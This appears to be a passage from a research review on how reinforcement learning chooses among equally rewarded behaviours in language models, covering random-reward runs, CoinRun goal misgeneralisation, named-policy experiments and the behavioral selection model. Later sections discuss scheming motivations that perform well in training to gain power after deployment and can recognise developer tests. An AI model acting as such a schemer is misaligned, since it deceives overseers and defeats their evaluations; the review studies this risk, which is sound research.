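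A fair random walk in log-odds can't explain the Qwen result by itself, because it would lower the average share of answers with code from its starting point of 65%. A reliable rise towards 95% needs some bias, from clipping or another part of the algorithm. The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, and the 2026 version proposes clipping. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

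### Equal rewards, unequal accuracy

The share of answers in each style is better evidence about exact ties than benchmark accuracy is. In the random-reward runs, code and plain language earned the same expected reward, and the style that was more common at the start came to dominate in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is the clearest case so far of a large model shifting between equally rewarded styles. It does not test the amplification theorem, which predicts no movement when nothing fails.

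Test accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has drifted towards one style, because the styles earn equal reward only in training. On the test, code was more than twice as accurate as plain language for this model, so a drift towards code looked like an improvement in mathematics. In a model whose common style is the less accurate one, a drift towards that style would lower accuracy, or barely change it if the model already used that style for 98% of its answers. The lack of gains in Llama and OLMo2 therefore doesn't show that their outputs stayed as varied as before.

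The same difference in accuracy limits what we can infer from these runs about ordinary RLVR. With a working checker, code and plain language would not have earned equal reward, and training on the true reward did go differently. The share of code rose sharply at first, then declined as the model got better at reasoning in plain language. Repeating the random-reward runs with and without clipping, on two equally accurate styles, would be a more direct test. If the model converged to the more common style only with clipping, the result would support Shao and colleagues' explanation. If it started with an even mix and converged to each style about equally often, with or without clipping, chance would be the better explanation.

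## Language-model experiments with policies that match in training and differ elsewhere

In the random-reward runs, code and plain language earned the same reward in training but differed in accuracy on the test. The choice between equally rewarded behaviours matters more when they do quite different things on the tasks a model is given after training. The training reward does not show which behaviour the model has learned, and further training on the same tasks does not reward switching to the other. Only tasks on which the behaviours differ can show which one it learned.

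### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode, so going for the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, agents often missed it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

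*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, found that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed randomly. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of these successes were probably incidental.

The problem largely goes away when training rewards the two behaviours differently. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in some training levels, and agents ignored it less often as the share of such levels rose. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents went for coins anywhere after training on levels with coins spread over only the last fifth. These experiments varied the training levels and not the agent's initial tendencies, so they don't show what determines which behaviour an agent learns when both are rewarded equally.

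### Named policies in a language model

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models in which the active policy is easy to identify. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on answers from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Each answer began with the character's name. Each multiple-choice science question carried a label, A or B. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

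The researchers then applied GRPO to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of name. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the underlying questions were the same. When trained on label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob. The same happened with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

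The effect also appeared without names, in a version where one policy reasoned in English and answered correctly only under label A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered correctly only under label B. Training on label B raised the share of Chinese reasoning on those questions from 42% to 97%. Under label A, which this training never included, the share also rose, from 40% to 95%, and correct answers fell from 55% to 11%. A policy selected on one set of tasks can thus become dominant on another.

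None of these runs tests a tie, because one policy earned a reward and the other refused. A larger version with twenty policies, each of which answered under three of six labels, doesn't test one either. The researchers trained it on labels A, D and F, and the only policy that answered under all three took over.

Training the twenty-policy model on label A alone would create a tie among the ten policies that answer under that label. If the ten kept equal shares, the model would still answer about 40% of the questions under each of the other five labels. If the model converged to one of them, it would answer under two of those five labels and refuse under the other three.

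### A tie between two cut-off years

One experiment in the paper does contain a tie. The labels were years, and the three policies, Cutoff-2024, Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026, each answered questions up to their own year and refused later ones. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mix of 80%, 15% and 5%, then trained it with GRPO on 2025 questions. Cutoff-2024 refuses those questions and earns nothing, while the other two policies answer them, so one behaviour fails and two tie, as in the running example.

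After this stage, the model used Cutoff-2025 81% of the time. The text of the paper doesn't give the other two shares, but Cutoff-2026's was at most 19%, so the ratio between the tied policies was at least 4.3 to 1. The table compares this with the theory's prediction, assuming that the policies start at their shares in the data mix and that each has its own logit.

| | Cutoff-2024 | Cutoff-2025 | Cutoff-2026 | Ratio of the tied policies |
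|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mix | 80% | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| Preserved ratio | 1% | 74% | 25% | 3 |
| Exact gradient, earlier | 12% | 81% | 7% | 11 |
| Exact gradient, later | 1% | 96.5% | 2.5% | 38 |

If the ratio had stayed at 3 to 1, Cutoff-2025 could not have exceeded 75%, so the result favours amplification. How strongly it does so depends on the missing shares. If Cutoff-2024 still had 12%, the result matches the exact gradient, but if it had disappeared, the ratio rose much less than that theory predicts.

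Several other explanations are possible:

- The ratio may have been above 3 to 1 before GRPO began. Cutoff-2024 had 78% after fine-tuning, which left 22% for the other two. If they had 17.8% and 4.2%, instead of 16.5% and 5.5%, the ratio was already 4.3 to 1.
- The tie may not have been exact. The fine-tuning data contained roughly 1,000 examples of Cutoff-2025 and 340 of Cutoff-2026, so the model may have learned to answer more accurately as Cutoff-2025.
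- The paper uses five random seeds unless it states otherwise. An average of 81% could come from five similar runs, or from four in which Cutoff-2025 took over and one in which Cutoff-2026 did.

It is also unclear how the policy shares were measured. One passage in the paper describes them as probabilities computed by the model, and another as counts of names in answers generated by always choosing the most likely next token. Such counts exaggerate any lead. If the model favoured one policy by 3 to 1 on every question, the counts would give that policy 100%. The 78% share after fine-tuning is close to the 80% in the data, which suggests that at least this figure is a probability.

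A second stage of GRPO, on 2026 questions, raised Cutoff-2026's share to 96%, so the first stage had not eliminated it. This doesn't distinguish between the theories, because even at a share of 2.5%, the policy would appear in about 18% of groups of eight answers. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because no policy answered them.

Researchers could improve the experiment by giving the two tied policies equal amounts of training, varying their starting ratio and reporting all three shares for every seed.

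### Hidden motivations

A policy's name is visible in its answers, but its motive may not be. Geodesic gives the example of a model that completes coding tasks while either happy or distressed. If the reward depends only on the code, it is the same in both states.

In Geodesic's toy model of ineffective, aligned and misaligned patterns of thought, each pattern c determines the chance of each action a, so its effective reward is

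R_c = Σₐ P(a given c) × rₐ

The aligned and misaligned patterns have the same effective reward on the training task, so their equations match those of a bandit with two equally rewarded behaviours and a third with lower reward.

The training curves of Geodesic's simulated runs were indistinguishable, and under the exact gradient some pairs match exactly. For example, if one run starts with the aligned pattern at 0.15 and the misaligned pattern at 0.05, and another starts with these values swapped, symmetry makes their training rewards equal at every step. The first run converges to the aligned pattern and the second to the misaligned one, so the runs can't be told apart by their reward curves.

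Real models may not behave this way, because the toy model assumes that each pattern is fixed, has its own logit and earns exactly the same reward as its rival. Geodesic itself suggests why the last assumption might fail. A model with a scheming motive, which cooperates only while that serves its goals, may sometimes defect during training. The scheming motive would then earn slightly less reward than an honest one, so even a large initial lead could shrink.

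Geodesic proposes testing the idea on language models by giving a model a harmless habit that doesn't affect the reward, such as calling bugs in code "goblins" in its reasoning. Researchers would vary how often the model shows the habit before reinforcement learning and measure how often it does afterwards. They could also check whether a habit persists on tasks outside training.

### Solutions close to the starting model

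Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those closest to the original model in KL divergence. If so, the starting policy would determine which of several equally rewarded policies the learner converges to, but not in the way that the amplification result describes.

"RL's Razor" compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For each method, dozens of models were trained with different settings and then tested on unrelated tasks to measure forgetting. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO had forgotten much less.

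A model's KL divergence from the original on the new task predicted how much it forgot, whichever method had trained it. For language models, a simple curve relating the two explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues also compared four methods to find out why GRPO stayed closer to the original model. Two trained on the model's own current answers and two on answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the original, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

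In the smaller experiment, a network classifies a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity (even or odd) counts as correct, so every image has five equally rewarded labels. On this task, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

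#### Does closeness mean a preserved ratio?

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of the policies that always succeed, the closest to the starting policy is the starting policy restricted to correct answers. This policy keeps the starting ratio of A to B, as the replicator equation does. They also state a theorem that policy gradients converge to this policy. However, the plain softmax gradient converges to A alone.

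The difference comes from the theorem's conditions. In the theorem, each round of training restricts the current policy to correct answers to form a target, then fits a new policy to that target. An exact fit would preserve the ratio of A to B, but a policy-gradient update takes only a small step towards the target, and that step raises A's logit more than B's.

The theorem allows inexact fits if their errors have a finite sum. For a softmax policy with separate logits, the error at each step is at least the new policy's failure rate, and under the exact gradient these failure rates add up to infinity, so the condition fails. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that neural networks may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and they offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

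The experimental finding can hold even while the ratio changes. The table gives the KL divergence from the starting policy, KL(new, start), for four ways of solving the running example:

| Policy | C at 1% | C at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of A to B preserved | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Exact softmax gradient | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| All successes use A | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| All successes use B | 1.15 | 1.20 |

After training of ordinary length, the softmax policy is still close to the nearest solution, although the ratio of A to B has risen from 1.67 to 3.8. Imitating someone else's answers could move the policy much further, especially if those answers all used B. Policy-gradient training should therefore produce a smaller divergence than supervised fine-tuning, whether it preserves the ratio or moderately amplifies it.

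Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the digit-task network on labels drawn from the closest successful policy, and it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. Since divergence predicts forgetting so well in this task, reinforcement learning probably ended further from the starting policy than it would have if it had preserved the ratios between the correct labels' probabilities. Amplification, sampling noise and shared parameters could each have caused this. Measuring how the probabilities of the five labels changed would help to separate these causes.

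### Goals that add up instead of competing

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to navigate mazes from images, with rewards that fit more than one goal. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching a red cross could have done equally well by heading for anything red or for any cross. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. They trained 298 agents, some on one goal and some on two in succession, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects.

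Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When agents learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross, their preference for red grew, but their preference for crosses was much weaker than that of agents trained only on the red cross.

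To explain these patterns, Brown and Young use a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a target level, and features that the network picks up easily get more of the increase. Suppose that the target is 6 and that shape learns twice as fast as colour. The model then gives:

| Before training on a red cross | Value of red afterwards | Value of crosses afterwards |
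|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 2 | 4 |
| Values red at 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Values red at 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent already reaches the goal because it is red, so it has nothing left to learn about crosses.

In Geodesic's model, the probabilities of the patterns sum to a fixed total, so one can rise only if others fall. In the maze model, by contrast, red and cross both count in favour of the same object, and neither displaces the other. If the learner updates their values equally fast, a starting lead in value stays the same size. Whether amplification applies to a language model's motives may therefore depend on whether those motives compete or jointly support the same action.

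The additive model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of cases that were not near-ties. Accuracy fell to 77.3% when the model used only the last stage of training, and to 87.1% when it used both stages but ignored their order. Earlier training therefore mattered, but the order of the stages had only a small effect overall. Each agent had a single random seed, and all used the same algorithm and type of network, so the results may not carry over to language models.

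### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply this kind of reasoning to advanced AI systems. They expect training to strengthen whichever motivations lead to behaviour that training rewards. Three very different types of motivation could all produce the most rewarded behaviour:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected by training.
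- A schemer has a long-term goal and performs well in training to gain influence that it can use later.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower drives that together earn the maximum reward on the training tasks.

These types could act identically in training but differently afterwards. A schemer would probably try to gain power once deployed, while a kludge might go on behaving as it did in training. The motivation that the developer intended may not be among the equally rewarded ones, because an honest model earns less reward if the reward has flaws that other models can exploit.

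Mallen and Shlegeris use what they call implicit priors to decide between equally rewarded motivations. These include habits from imitating human text, a preference for simple or fast computations, and the number of different goals that would lead to each type of motivation. They compare the result roughly to Bayesian inference, with reward as the evidence. Under Bayes's rule, evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well leaves their odds unchanged, so the analogy matches the replicator equation, which preserves the ratio between equally rewarded behaviours. The plain softmax gradient would instead exaggerate the initial odds, and a slightly more common motivation could end up dominant.

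Readers of the post objected to some of these priors. One argued that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. The post counts far more schemers than fitness-seekers, but a higher count alone doesn't give a motivation a higher prior probability. Another reader suggested that slow thinking can matter only by lowering reward, which would make speed part of selection rather than a prior. The reply was that a network's limited depth restricts how many sequential steps it can compute, whatever the reward.

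Another objection was that the first dangerous systems will probably be far from optimal, so priors deserve more attention than maximal fitness. The post partly accepts this, noting that many current models probably never discover some ways of cheating that training would reward, and so stay closer to their pretrained behaviour.

Mallen and Shlegeris also concede that their model would be of little use if motivations depend heavily on the path of training, with what the system has already learned shaping each update. Amplification and early sampling noise are simple examples of this dependence. Developers can also break a tie between motivations by testing models on tasks outside training and rejecting those that behave badly. This favours the intended motivation if the tests are reliable, but it can also favour a schemer that recognises the tests.

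A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the original left out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI system's motivations. It also predicts that systems with better memory and communication will influence one another after deployment, much as people do through culture, so their motivations could keep changing after training has selected one of several equally rewarded behaviours.
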